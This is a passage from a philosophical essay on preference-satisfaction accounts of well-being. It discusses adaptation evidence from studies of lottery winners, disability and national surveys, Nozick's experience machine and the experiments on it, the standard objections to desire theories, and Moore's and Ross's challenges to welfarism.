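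But Barnes's reply doesn't show that disabled people do as well as they would without their disabilities. Someone can know that she loves her life without knowing how much she would have loved a different one. Barnes's argument also doesn't extend to every deprived person. We have plenty of independent evidence of the harm malnutrition does, including the complaints of malnourished people.

The entry divides adaptation to disability into several processes, which a preference theorist should distinguish. A newly blind woman who learns to read Braille satisfies her old desire to read by a new method. If she gives up painting and takes up the cello, she changes her goals. If darkness stops distressing her, she has got used to it, so she feels better, but she may still want to see. Almost any theory counts learning Braille as a gain. Critics of the preference view focus on the change of goals,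 because the view counts that change as a gain even when nothing else improves.

### Discounting preferences by their cause

A preference theorist who is still uneasy about the servant could refuse to count preferences with a bad cause. This would seem to deal with the fox, the servant and the people of B*.

Dietz's example of the hypnotised woman counts against this, since the book seems to benefit her once she wants it. The same holds for desires that come from deprivation. Suppose a woman who never expected land of her own has come to care a great deal about three pots of herbs on her windowsill. If her desire for them doesn't count because poverty caused it, then smashing the pots harms her only if it frustrates her other desires. That is a terrible implication, especially for a theory that was supposed to take her deprivation seriously.

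Discounting also understates how badly off she is. Suppose she has five satisfied desires, four of them adaptive. The discount lowers her score from 5 to 1, but she still has no frustrated desires, so the theory doesn't imply that her life is bad. To imply that, it would have to include the desires she would have had in better conditions and count them as frustrated. Getting what she would have wanted would then count as a benefit even if she doesn't want it, much as it does under rigidified actualism.

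A theorist could count adaptive desires at half their strength. Smashing the woman's pots would then harm her half as much as smashing a rich gardener's pots would harm him, even if both cared equally about their pots, and that seems hard to justify.

The discount would also leave in place the implication that made adaptation worrying. Dietz points out that, on a theory of this kind, people still do better by acquiring more satisfied desires, as long as those desires have the right cause.

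The cause of a preference can still be good evidence about it. If a woman says she is content, but her husband is listening or she has never heard that anyone lives differently, we have reason to doubt that her answer shows what she wants. That is a reason to find out more about her preferences, but not to ignore them once we know what they are.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The argument so far assumes only that people could adapt completely. But if nearly everyone did, the preference view would imply that actual lives are about equally good, however much their conditions varied. Some psychologists have suggested something similar about happiness.

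The study that people cite most often is by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*. They were testing adaptation level theory, on which a great stroke of luck does less for happiness than people expect. Ordinary pleasures seem dull next to the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys wear off. They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. Each person rated his or her happiness from 0 to 5, along with the pleasure of everyday activities such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke:

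| Group | Happiness before the event | Happiness now | Expected future happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The controls had experienced no such event, so they rated an earlier period of their lives. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday things. The accident victims rated their present happiness above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers.

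But the groups in the table weren't equally happy. The accident victims scored 0.86 below the controls, a large gap on a scale of five points. They also remembered their past as happier than the other groups did, and Brickman and colleagues thought that this contrast didn't make them any happier in the present.

The result for the winners is also weak, because the study could have missed a moderate increase in happiness. In a simple comparison of two groups of 22, a difference has to exceed about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary between people) to count as statistically significant. The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents, only participants' memories.

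In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger used the name "disability paradox" for the gap between disabled people's reports about their lives and outsiders' expectations. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. People connected a good quality of life with a balance of body, mind and spirit and with their relationships to others. The ratings are good evidence against the assumption that serious disability ruins a life, but they aren't evidence of complete adaptation, since nearly half of the group gave a lower rating and the study had no matching group of people without disabilities.

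Avram Hiller's 2023 review, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, covers many more studies. Most of them find that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and that people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. Hiller argues that prejudice and bad social arrangements don't explain the whole difference. He also finds strong support for the claim that most disabled people have good lives.

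### Following the same people over time

In panel studies, researchers ask the same people the same questions every year. They can then compare a person's answers from before and after an event, so they don't have to rely on her memory.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used two such panels in 2007 to study people who became disabled, 679 of them in Germany and 272 in Britain. The German panel followed its participants for an average of about seven years before the disability began and about seven years after. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British data, estimated that people recovered between 30 and 50 per cent of the loss, with less recovery from severe disabilities. The two studies differ on how much people adapt, but neither found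 that they adapt completely.

Unemployment has a similar effect. A 2004 study by Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over fifteen years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they didn't return to their earlier level even after they found work again. Those who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time, although a theory of adaptation would predict that they had got used to it.

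People adapt to some events much more fully. In another analysis of the German panel, Lucas and colleagues found that people became a little more satisfied around the time they married, and on average were back near their old level within a few years. But individuals may differ widely from that average. Replication Index (2026) objects, in a textbook chapter on adaptation theory, that the theory can't explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who have been happy together for fifty years.

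In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with players who had had the same chance of winning. Only luck separated these groups, so the prize is the best explanation of any systematic difference between them. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. It was small, at about 0.04 of a standard deviation for each 100,000 dollars. At that rate, even half a million dollars would add only about 0.2, which a study of 22 winners would probably miss. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still, so money seems to have changed how people judged their lives more than how they felt from day to day.

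The differences between countries are much larger. The *World Happiness Report* uses a question that asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In its 2025 edition, which averages three years of answers, Finland came first with 7.74 and Afghanistan last with 1.36. Many Afghans have had decades to get used to war and poverty, so such a low score would be hard to explain if people adapted quickly and completely. Afghanistan's score was about 3.6 in the 2018 edition and fell as conditions in the country got worse, so it doesn't reflect a fixed habit of Afghan respondents.

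### What these ratings measure

These studies record how satisfied people say they are, not whether their preferences are satisfied. Paul, for example, would have rated his marriage highly. A man who can no longer walk may be as cheerful as before and still want to walk. Someone with depression may rate her life poorly even though she has most of what she wants.

Health researchers ask questions that come closer to measuring preferences. They ask how many years of life someone would give up to be free of a condition (a *time trade-off*), or what risk of death she would accept for a cure (a *standard gamble*). If she no longer wanted to be rid of the condition, we would expect her to give up no years and accept no risk. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that both methods give variable and unreliable results.

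People may also use the same scale differently. A seven from a Finn and a seven from an Afghan might not stand for the same degree of satisfaction, and collecting more responses can't settle whether they do. The ladder has the same problem as the zero-one rule, because each person supplies her own best and worst possible life. Panel studies are less exposed to this problem because they compare a person with herself, but her standards may still change. After an accident, she may use "very satisfied" to mean very satisfied for someone in her condition.

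That kind of change would make recovery look more complete than it was, because people would rate their lives higher without favouring them any more than before. So it can't easily explain why ratings stay low for years after a disability. Lottery winners may raise their standards, in which case the Swedish study understates what they gained. Even if the ratings measure mood, which might stay low after every preference had adapted, it would be surprising if millions of people had exactly what they wanted and still told interviewers that their lives were close to the worst they could imagine.

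The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that adaptation makes actual lives equal. People recover more from hardship than others expect, and some recover completely, but severe disability, unemployment and living in a very poor or violent country leave lasting differences in how satisfied people say they are. The problems with the scales make the size of these differences uncertain. A preference theorist can accept the surveys and say that our universe is much better for some of its inhabitants than for others. B* remains possible, but its people would have to be far more adaptable than we are.

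## The standard objections to preference-satisfaction accounts

The surveys of lottery winners and disabled people record how satisfied people feel, so a universe's inhabitants could score very high on them even if they were wrong about almost everything in it. We can ask whether such a universe would be good for its inhabitants without supposing that anyone has altered their values. Most of the standard objections to preference accounts can also be raised without supposing this.

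### Satisfaction inside a machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. Someone who plugs in chooses her experiences in advance, then floats in a tank with electrodes in her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick thinks that most of us wouldn't plug in for life, and that our refusal shows we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

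Nozick suggests several things we might care about. We want to write a novel as well as to have the experience of writing it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks nobody who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Other machines could provide some of these things. A transformation machine would turn us into the sort of people we'd like to be, and a result machine would bring about whatever we would have achieved. Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

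In a later discussion from 1989, he asks what we would wish for our children. Suppose an artist is proud of his work, but his critics and friends only pretend to admire it, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. He never finds out, and he enjoys his success because he thinks it is real. Few parents would want this life for a child, however happy it felt.

These cases count against any theory on which only states of mind matter, including a preference theory on which people need only believe that they have what they want. Suppose someone gave the people of B lenses and nose filters that made their foul rivers seem clean. They would feel as satisfied as the people of A. But on the standard preference view, their preference for clean rivers would still be unsatisfied, because the rivers would still be foul.

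### Experiments on the machine

Most people might value reality even if contact with it isn't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. If most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for them. But people might refuse to enter the experience machine for other reasons, such as status quo bias, an unreasonable attachment to things as they are.

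In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the case. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. In one version they would wake up as inmates of a maximum-security prison, and in another as millionaires in Monaco.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the status quo altogether. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris himself.

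Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The results of all these experiments were:

| Researcher | Case | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 50% |
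| Weijers | Boris, with much more pleasure in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% |

De Brigard's results suggest that many people prefer the life they think they already have. But only 24 students answered the prison version, and his cases favour the machine by making it the status quo. Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's cases also treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone who stays in the machine because she would miss her friends isn't showing a bias towards the familiar.

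Status quo bias doesn't explain the whole difference between Nozick's case and Boris's either. In an earlier experiment, Weijers compared two versions of the Boris story, only one of which removed the status quo. Support for the machine was about 48 per cent in one and just over 60 per cent in the other, a much smaller difference than the gap between 16 and 54.5 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who didn't accept the terms of Nozick's story. About a third of those who refused his machine gave reasons that conflicted with it, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers concludes that his own case provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

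Rowland objects that Weijers's participants may have valued reality but thought the extra pleasure mattered more. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. When both options offered equal pleasure, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality. They weren't offered the answer "it makes no difference", but they explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it.

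This is good evidence that most people think reality matters for its own sake. It doesn't show how much they think it matters, because even a slight preference decides the choice when everything else is equal. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion. Neither is likely to explain the refusals in Rowland's experiment, since Boris starts a new life whichever option he takes and the machine never malfunctions.

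### Whether the machine also threatens the preference view

Someone who wants real friends can't get them in the experience machine, so the standard preference view explains why the machine would be bad for her. Philosophers have therefore tended to treat the machine as a problem for hedonists alone. In 2017 Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argued that if it is a serious problem for hedonists, it is one for desire theorists too.

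The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a minority of people want to plug into the experience machine, and that on a standard desire theory their lives would go better if they did. Suppose Lena wants pleasant experiences and doesn't care what causes them. A life in the machine would satisfy her preferences completely. Anyone who thinks such a life is poor, whoever leads it, has to reject the preference view along with hedonism.

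Nozick himself thought that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore didn't object that the experience machine fails to give us what we want, since that would make getting whatever we desire the standard. Parfit's objective list theorist explains people's aversion to deception in the same way.

A preference theorist can reply that Lena's life is good for her. When most of us imagine being in the tank, we still want real friends, but Lena doesn't. This is a reasonable explanation of why the tank seems worse to us than it would be for her. But it doesn't refute Nozick, who thinks Lena is missing something whether or not she wants it.

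The reply also implies that, on the preference view, if someone altered everybody to be like Lena and then put them all in tanks, their universe would be as good as A. So the machine is a problem for the preference view for the same reason that B* is.

### Desires about strangers

A preference can also be satisfied without affecting the person who has it. Parfit imagines that he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If satisfying any of a person's preferences makes their life go better, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

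He would exclude this preference because it isn't about his own life. Greaves and Lederman describe the same fix for people who want to give to charity, since satisfying that wish doesn't seem to be part of the giver's own well-being. But this fix also excludes a football supporter's delight in her team's victory, and a theory that counts only what a person is aware of excludes the affair that Paul never discovered.

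A theorist could combine the two, counting a preference if it is about the person's own life or if she is aware that it has been satisfied. The supporter then gains from the victory and Paul loses from the affair, but Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears of. Some cases will still be borderline, such as the exile whose child dies in an avalanche. The stranger case is a good reason to restrict the preference view, but hardly a reason to abandon it.

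### Mistaken desires

In Greaves and Lederman's example of a mistaken preference, Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train. He thinks he must leave home at six, so he prefers to leave then, although he would otherwise like more time at home. In fact he could leave at half past six, so leaving at six isn't better for him, even though he prefers it.

They would correct this by asking what Ahmed would prefer if he knew the facts. A simpler fix is to count only what people want for its own sake. Ahmed wants to leave early only to catch the train. The things he wants for their own sake are catching it and perhaps spending longer at home, and leaving at half past gives him both.

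Other unwise choices don't depend on a false belief. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) considers someone who has unprotected sex with a stranger despite a high risk of HIV. She may know the risk and want the sex for its own sake. The essay weighs that preference against those she will have later, including her preference not to be ill. Heathwood responds to similar cases by distinguishing what is good for someone in itself from what is good for her on the whole. The sex satisfies one of her preferences, but the illness may frustrate many others. This seems right, so a preference theorist can criticise many foolish choices without appealing to what an ideally informed person would want.

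But people can also be wrong about the thing they want for its own sake. Suppose Ines wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, but she knows surgery only from films and would find the work tedious and frightening. Judged by her present preferences, a surgeon's life would be good for her. On Bykvist's account it wouldn't, because she would disfavour that life once she was leading it. So this case is a problem only for theorists who give priority to what people want in advance.

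A person can also want something without liking it. Someone with an electrode in her brain might keep pressing the button that stimulates it without enjoying the stimulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that she would usually prefer not to want the stimulation, and that this preference could override the first. But a theorist still has to weigh the two preferences because, as Parfit's example of pain shows, we can't ignore every desire that someone would rather not have.

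### Cruel and pointless desires

These repairs don't exclude fully informed people's preferences. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most prefer a life of causing as much pain as he can without being caught. The preference view implies that this life is best for him.

The usual reply is that what is best for a sadistic torturer may be terrible overall. We resent it when cruel people flourish, and we couldn't if cruelty by itself made their lives go badly. An objective list theorist can count sadistic pleasure among the things that are bad for a person, as Parfit does in his example of such a list. But then the more the torturer enjoys his work, the worse it is for him, which seems implausible. The usual reply seems good as long as the question is only how well the torturer's own life goes.

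Excluding preferences to harm others doesn't help with Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, since he hurts nobody. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could instead make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, but he still prefers to count grass. The preference view implies that counting grass could be better for him.

Rawls accepted that counting grass would be central to this man's good. That is easier to accept if we imagine that he gets up eager to start, takes pride in his accuracy, and would be miserable at a desk. It would be odd to tell him he'd be better off taking up mathematics. A critic can agree but still think he would have been better off as someone who loved mathematics. The preference view implies that he wouldn't have been, if he would be equally satisfied in either life. So the critic is comparing two lives in which the same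 person wants different things, as we do when we compare A with B*.

A defender might say that informed people never want such things. Parfit doesn't think this reply is adequate, because if even an imaginary person could be informed and still prefer something bad for him, then satisfying informed preferences isn't what makes a life good. The theory might still be right about everyone who actually exists, but only because none of them happen to have informed preferences for things that are bad for them.

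The Center on Long-Term Risk essay imagines an even stranger case, a pig whose overriding desire is for someone to torture it. The pig doesn't enjoy the torture, yet its desire grows stronger as the torture goes on. The essay compares the pig's brain to an electorate. Suppose its emotional centre sends a message against the torture, and a fault reverses the message before it reaches the part that controls action. The pig then behaves as if it wanted the torture, but the essay would give most weight to the emotional centre's original message. If agony consists partly in wanting it to stop, the pig has a strong frustrated preference after all. This answer is plausible for the pig, but it doesn't apply to the grass counter, whose brain has no such division.

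### Self-sacrifice

If well-being is getting what one most wants, it can be hard to see how anyone could knowingly sacrifice her own good. The philosopher Mark Overvold raised this problem in 1980. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He understands what will happen and wants to do this more than anything else he could do. The preference view then seems to imply that he did what was best for himself, and so made no sacrifice, since a sacrifice has to leave a person worse off.

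Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that require the person to exist. The soldier's comrades can survive without him, so his wish for their survival doesn't count towards his good. His wish to see his daughter grow up does count, and his death frustrates it. This is close to Parfit's restriction to preferences about one's own life.

Heathwood replied in 2011 that a theorist who adds up satisfactions can allow for self-sacrifice without any such restriction, because what someone most wants to do at a given moment may not bring the most satisfaction over a whole life. Suppose the soldier's wish to save his comrades counts for 100, and that if he survived he would satisfy other wishes worth 1,000 over the next fifty years. Even if his comrades' deaths counted as −100, surviving would give him 900. Dying to save them would give him 100, so he would be worse off even though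 he did what he most wanted.

Heathwood's reply is convincing for summing theories. It is less useful to a theorist who relies on preferences about whole lives, because the soldier may prefer the short life in which he saves his comrades to the long one in which he doesn't. The theorist would have to separate how much he wants that life for his own sake from how much he wants it for theirs, and the soldier himself may be unable to say.

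### Wanting to be badly off

People sometimes want their own lives to go badly, perhaps because they feel guilty. Suppose this is Greta's only preference. If it is satisfied, she has everything she wants, so the preference view implies that her life goes well. But then her preference isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, she has nothing she wants, so the view implies that her life goes badly, which satisfies her preference. The view therefore leads to a contradiction in both cases.

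The contradiction doesn't always arise if Greta wants other things too. Let her guilty wish have a strength of 5, added to her total if it is satisfied and subtracted if it is frustrated. She is badly off if the total is below zero. What happens then depends on her other preferences:

| Total from her other preferences | Total if the wish is satisfied | Total if the wish is frustrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
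| 8 | 13 | 3 | She is well off and the wish is frustrated |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | Contradiction |
| −8 | −3 | −13 | She is badly off and the wish is satisfied |

In the middle row, her guilty wish to be badly off can't be satisfied, because satisfying it would put her at 7, where she isn't badly off. It can't be frustrated either, because frustrating it would put her at −3, where she is. The paradox arises whenever her other preferences leave her close enough to zero that the wish determines whether she is badly off.

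Heathwood replies that desires can be paradoxical whatever well-being is. If someone's only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied exactly when it isn't. This resembles the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false", which no one attributes to a theory of welfare. The philosopher Ben Bradley set out the problem in detail in 2007 and argued that no defence of the affected theories fully succeeds. Greta's wish seems possible, and an objective list theorist can describe her without contradiction as lacking friends, health and knowledge and being glad of it.

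In 2009 Bradford Skow defended the preference view by arguing that preferences can be partly satisfied. Suppose Greta's only wish is to be badly off, and it is half satisfied. The wish then adds as much to her welfare as it subtracts, so her total is 0. Someone at 0 is neither well off nor badly off, which we might describe as half of what Greta wanted, so the case is consistent. But if Greta wants her total to be below 0, that wish can't be half satisfied, and the contradiction returns.

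Bykvist's version of the preference view avoids the contradiction in another way, because it makes the value of Greta's life for her depend on whether she favours it, not on whether some wish of hers comes true. If she favours her life because she believes it is bad for her, then it is good for her and her belief is false. If she knew all the facts, she would have to give up that belief. She might then stop favouring her life, and it would no longer be good for her. Full information could therefore leave her without any stable attitude.

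Heathwood's comparison with self-referential puzzles makes the paradox look less damaging, but Bradley is right that the comparison doesn't explain what is true of Greta. The problem is real, though it concerns only people with a very unusual wish.

### What a better-informed person would want

Many preference theorists answer the objection about mistaken desires by counting only idealised preferences. They disagree about how far to idealise. As Greaves and Lederman note, some require the improved preferences to fit the person's existing fundamental values, while others let new information change those values. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay calls it troubling that different procedures can give significantly different results, but recommends choosing a plausible procedure rather than giving up on idealisation.

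It is also unclear whether anyone could have all the relevant information at once. In 1994 David Sobel argued that someone who knew what every possible life was like might be unable to appreciate a life that depends on not knowing about the others. His example was the life of an Amish person who has never considered living any other way. Similarly, an adviser who had lived in twenty cities might be unable to appreciate what the village is like for Marta.

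Even if full information were possible, it might not produce agreement. Bykvist describes someone deciding whether to marry. If she stays single, she will have modest standards for marriage and prefer being married. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideals, find that her marriage falls short of them, and prefer being single:

| If she is | Attitude to single life | Attitude to married life |
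|---|---|---|
| single | −2 | 0 |
| married | 8 | 6 |

Even if both possible selves had all the facts, including exactly what the marriage would be like and how they would feel about it, they could still disagree, because they differ over how much to ask of a marriage. Neither would have made a factual mistake or reasoned badly. If the single self holds a religious ideal on which marriage is sacred, she would not have to change her mind on learning that she would stop favouring marriage.

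A theorist could secure agreement by defining ideal preferences as those that track what is objectively worth wanting. But these preferences would then be what Bykvist calls an "idle wheel", and the account would no longer be subjectivist.

Under this definition, preferences also can't make one of two equally worthwhile lives better for a particular person. If fishing and surgery are equally worth wanting, everyone's ideal self is indifferent between them, so their ideal selves' preferences can't make the village better for Marta or the operating theatre better for Ines. The preference view was appealing partly because it allowed for such differences.

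Greaves and Lederman therefore rule out any idealisation that relies on a prior claim about what is better for someone, such as the claim that a life of counting grass is worthless. Sidgwick used an idealisation of this sort. He rejected the purely factual desire account and held that someone's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Parfit observes that the things reason supports might be those on an objective list. On such an account, the grass counter's preference can be faulty even though he knows all the facts, but nothing he himself cares about makes it faulty.

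### Applying the repairs to the rivers

Most of these repairs leave the tie between A and B* in place, because the people of B* can meet their requirements:

| What the theorist counts | Why the people of B* can qualify |
|---|---|
| Preferences about one's own life | They drink from the rivers and swim in them |
| Satisfactions that enter awareness | They see and smell the water every day |
| Things wanted for their own sake | They love foul water for itself |
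| Preferences without factual mistakes | They know what is in the water and what it does |
| Coherent preferences | They rank foul water above muddy water, and muddy above clean |

The people of B* also pass Nozick's test of contact with reality. Unlike the people of B who wear filters, they aren't wrong about their rivers.

Full information helps against a careless alteration of people's preferences. If someone made people love foul water but left them afraid of disease, those people would change their minds once they understood why they were ill. A more thorough alteration would also remove the fear, so understanding the cause would not change their minds.

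Idealising from a person's original values could make more difference. The first generation in B* once loved clean rivers, and if they knew everything and still had their old values, they would presumably want the rivers clean. But this informed preference would conflict with what they now love, and a theorist would have to explain why values they no longer have should determine what is good for them. This method also doesn't apply to a girl born in B* a century later, whose original values include a love of foul water.

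An endorsement theory can still break the tie. It would also answer the objection about pointless desires, because counting grass could then be worth less than doing mathematics. But a critic who accepts a standard of worth independent of preferences doesn't need the story about altered people, because she can make the same objection about the grass counter, whom nobody has altered.

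## Whether a universe that is good for its inhabitants is good

Suppose the preference view survives every objection, so that A, with its clean rivers, and B*, with its foul rivers and altered people, are equally good for their inhabitants. Someone can still think that A is the better universe. To conclude that the two are equally good overall, we need another premise:

1. A and B* are equally good for their inhabitants.
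2. How good a universe is overall depends only on how well its inhabitants' lives go.
3. Therefore, A and B* are equally good overall.

The second premise is *welfarism*, the claim that only well-being has *final value*, or value for its own sake. In *Welfarism*, Bramble describes it as a theory of what makes some possible worlds better than others, and distinguishes it from theories of how we should act.

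The preference view doesn't imply welfarism. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Beckstead divides utilitarianism into the claim that right action is doing the most good, the claim that goodness reduces to what is good for individual sentient beings, and a theory of what well-being consists in. The preference view is a theory of well-being, so people can combine it with welfarism or reject welfarism and keep it:

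| | Only well-being has final value | Other things have final value too |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being is preference satisfaction** | A and B* are equally good overall | A and B* are equally good for their inhabitants, but A can be better overall |
| **Well-being also depends on what is worth having** | A can be better for its inhabitants, and so better overall | A can be better in both ways |

### Counting people and comparing them

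Even a welfarist may rank one universe above another when everyone in both is equally well off. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), compares a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. He prefers the larger universe, but admits that he wouldn't know how to argue with someone who felt differently.

Bramble's example of human extinction raises the same issue. A future generation unanimously decides to be the last. None of them wants children or cares whether humanity continues, so they all get what they want, and no later people exist for whom the decision could be bad. The decision still seems very bad. A welfarist who adds up well-being can explain why, since the people who would have come later would have had good lives. A welfarist who goes by the average can't, unless those later lives would have raised the average.

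A and B* avoid this problem because they have the same number of inhabitants. But altering people changes whom they meet and when they conceive children, so after a few generations the two universes would contain different people. A girl born in B* a century after the alteration would never have existed in A, so A can't be better for her. According to *narrow* welfarism, one universe can be better than another only if some of the same individuals exist in both, and we could compare A and B* only by those individuals.

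Narrow welfarism also ranks some universes in a circle. In Bramble's example, the first universe contains Adam at welfare level 2 and Bill at level 1, the second contains Bill at 2 and Cassie at 1, and the third contains Cassie at 2 and Adam at 1. On this view, the second universe is better than the first because Bill, the only person in both, is better off in the second. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second because of Cassie, and the first is better than the third because of Adam. Wide welfarism ignores who the inhabitants are and counts all three universes as equally good. Anyone who wants to show that A and B* are equally good throughout their histories should rely on the wide version.

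### What speaks for welfarism

Welfarism explains why many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. It also explains what health, pleasure and peace have in common, since each seems good mainly because it makes lives go better.

Bramble also reports the philosopher Simon Keller's argument that people who reject welfarism may have to make somebody worse off for the sake of a value that does nobody any good. Suppose a visitor to B* cleans the rivers because she thinks clean rivers are good in themselves. She would take away something everyone there loves and give them something they hate. Bramble calls this kind of attitude fetishistic, and the charge seems fair.

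Keller's argument is less damaging when nobody loses anything. If we could bring about either A or B*, and their people would be equally satisfied, nobody would lose any well-being if we chose A for its rivers. The argument is good evidence that well-being matters more than clean rivers, but it doesn't show that the rivers can't be a reason to choose A when well-being is equal.

### Moore's two worlds

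Henry Sidgwick wrote that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did consider it rational. He asks us to imagine two worlds where nobody has ever lived or ever could. One is the most beautiful we can imagine, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in exquisite proportions, and the other is the ugliest, a heap of filth. Moore thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. He also thinks we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if we could do nothing more valuable.

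If Moore is right, welfarism is false, whatever well-being is. Neither of his two worlds has inhabitants whose preferences could be satisfied or frustrated, so an antifrustrationist, for example, would score both at zero. Moore adds that if beauty is good when nobody sees it, it also contributes some value to a universe whose people enjoy it. The clean rivers would then make A better than B* even though the people in both are equally satisfied.

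But they might not make it much better. Later in the book, Moore agreed with Sidgwick that the mere existence of beauty has negligible value compared with enjoying it. A negligible value can break a tie, but it doesn't explain why B* seems so much worse than A to its critics.

Moore's account of enjoyment helps them more. He held that appreciating something beautiful with the appropriate emotion is very good, but that feeling the same emotion towards something ugly is often positively bad. The delight that the people of B* take in their rivers would then make B* worse. Oddly, B would be better than B* in this one respect, because its miserable inhabitants hate their foul water, which is the right attitude to have towards it.

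A welfarist can object that we can't compare Moore's two worlds without picturing them, and that picturing the heap of filth disgusts us even though nobody in the example sees it. Moore tells us to fill the ugly world with whatever disgusts us most, so a reader in B* might fill it with clear streams and conclude that a world of sludge was better. Moore needs a standard of beauty that applies to both us and that reader, and he doesn't give one in the example. He hoped only that some people would agree with him, and his example seems to be weak evidence against welfarism.

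### Ross's two worlds

The British philosopher W. D. Ross compared two worlds that contain equal amounts of pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. In one, people act from good motives, and in the other they act from bad ones. Ross thought the virtuous world was better, and concluded that virtue is good in itself.

A hedonist can reply that virtuous people usually make one another happier, so we may prefer their world because we expect it to contain more pleasure. Ross answered that pain also has natural causes. He supposed that the virtuous world had so much more disease that the two worlds contained equal pleasure. The encyclopedia suggests a further reply, that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure and to look after the sick in the meantime, so their world would still do better in the long run.

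Ross's example is about pleasure, so we adapt it here to test the preference view. In both universes, each person gets 5 units of preference satisfaction from her own projects. In the kind universe, people help one another because they care about one another, which adds 3 for each person, but an incurable disease subtracts 4. In the spiteful universe, nobody falls ill, but people cheat and humiliate one another whenever they can, which subtracts 1 for each person. The total is 4 per person in both universes, but the kind one still seems better.

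A welfarist could say that we admire the people and mistake this for a judgement about how good their universe is. Bramble describes a similar reply by Irwin Goldstein, who thought malicious pleasure was good for the person who felt it, although it was bad of that person to feel it. The welfarist's reply may explain some of our preference for the kind universe. But it would be strange to learn that one of these universes was about to exist and not care which, and the adapted example seems to me better evidence against welfarism than Moore's empty worlds are.

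An appeal to virtue doesn't show that A is better than B*, because the people of B* may be just as kind and honest as the people of A. A critic could use virtue to rank A above B* only if loving foul water were a vice.

Bramble quotes another comparison from Ross, in which two universes contain the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought few people would hesitate to call the first much better. *Impure* welfarists can agree with him, because they think the value of a person's well-being can depend on whether she deserves it, how well-being is distributed, or what kind of well-being it is. *Pure* welfarists count only how well off individuals are. Some of them reply that wicked people can't really flourish, but a preference theorist can't say this if the wicked are getting what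 they want.

Anyone who thinks something besides well-being has value must also decide how much weight to give it. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. One of his arguments was that we habitually recognise a duty to become morally better, but rarely if ever a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, objects that even if this were true, it wouldn't make virtue infinitely better than pleasure, and that preventing a great deal of pain seems worth a small loss of virtue. Skelton (2011) notes that the philosopher Hastings Rashdall also valued virtue more highly than pleasure, but thought that enough of a lower good could outweigh it.

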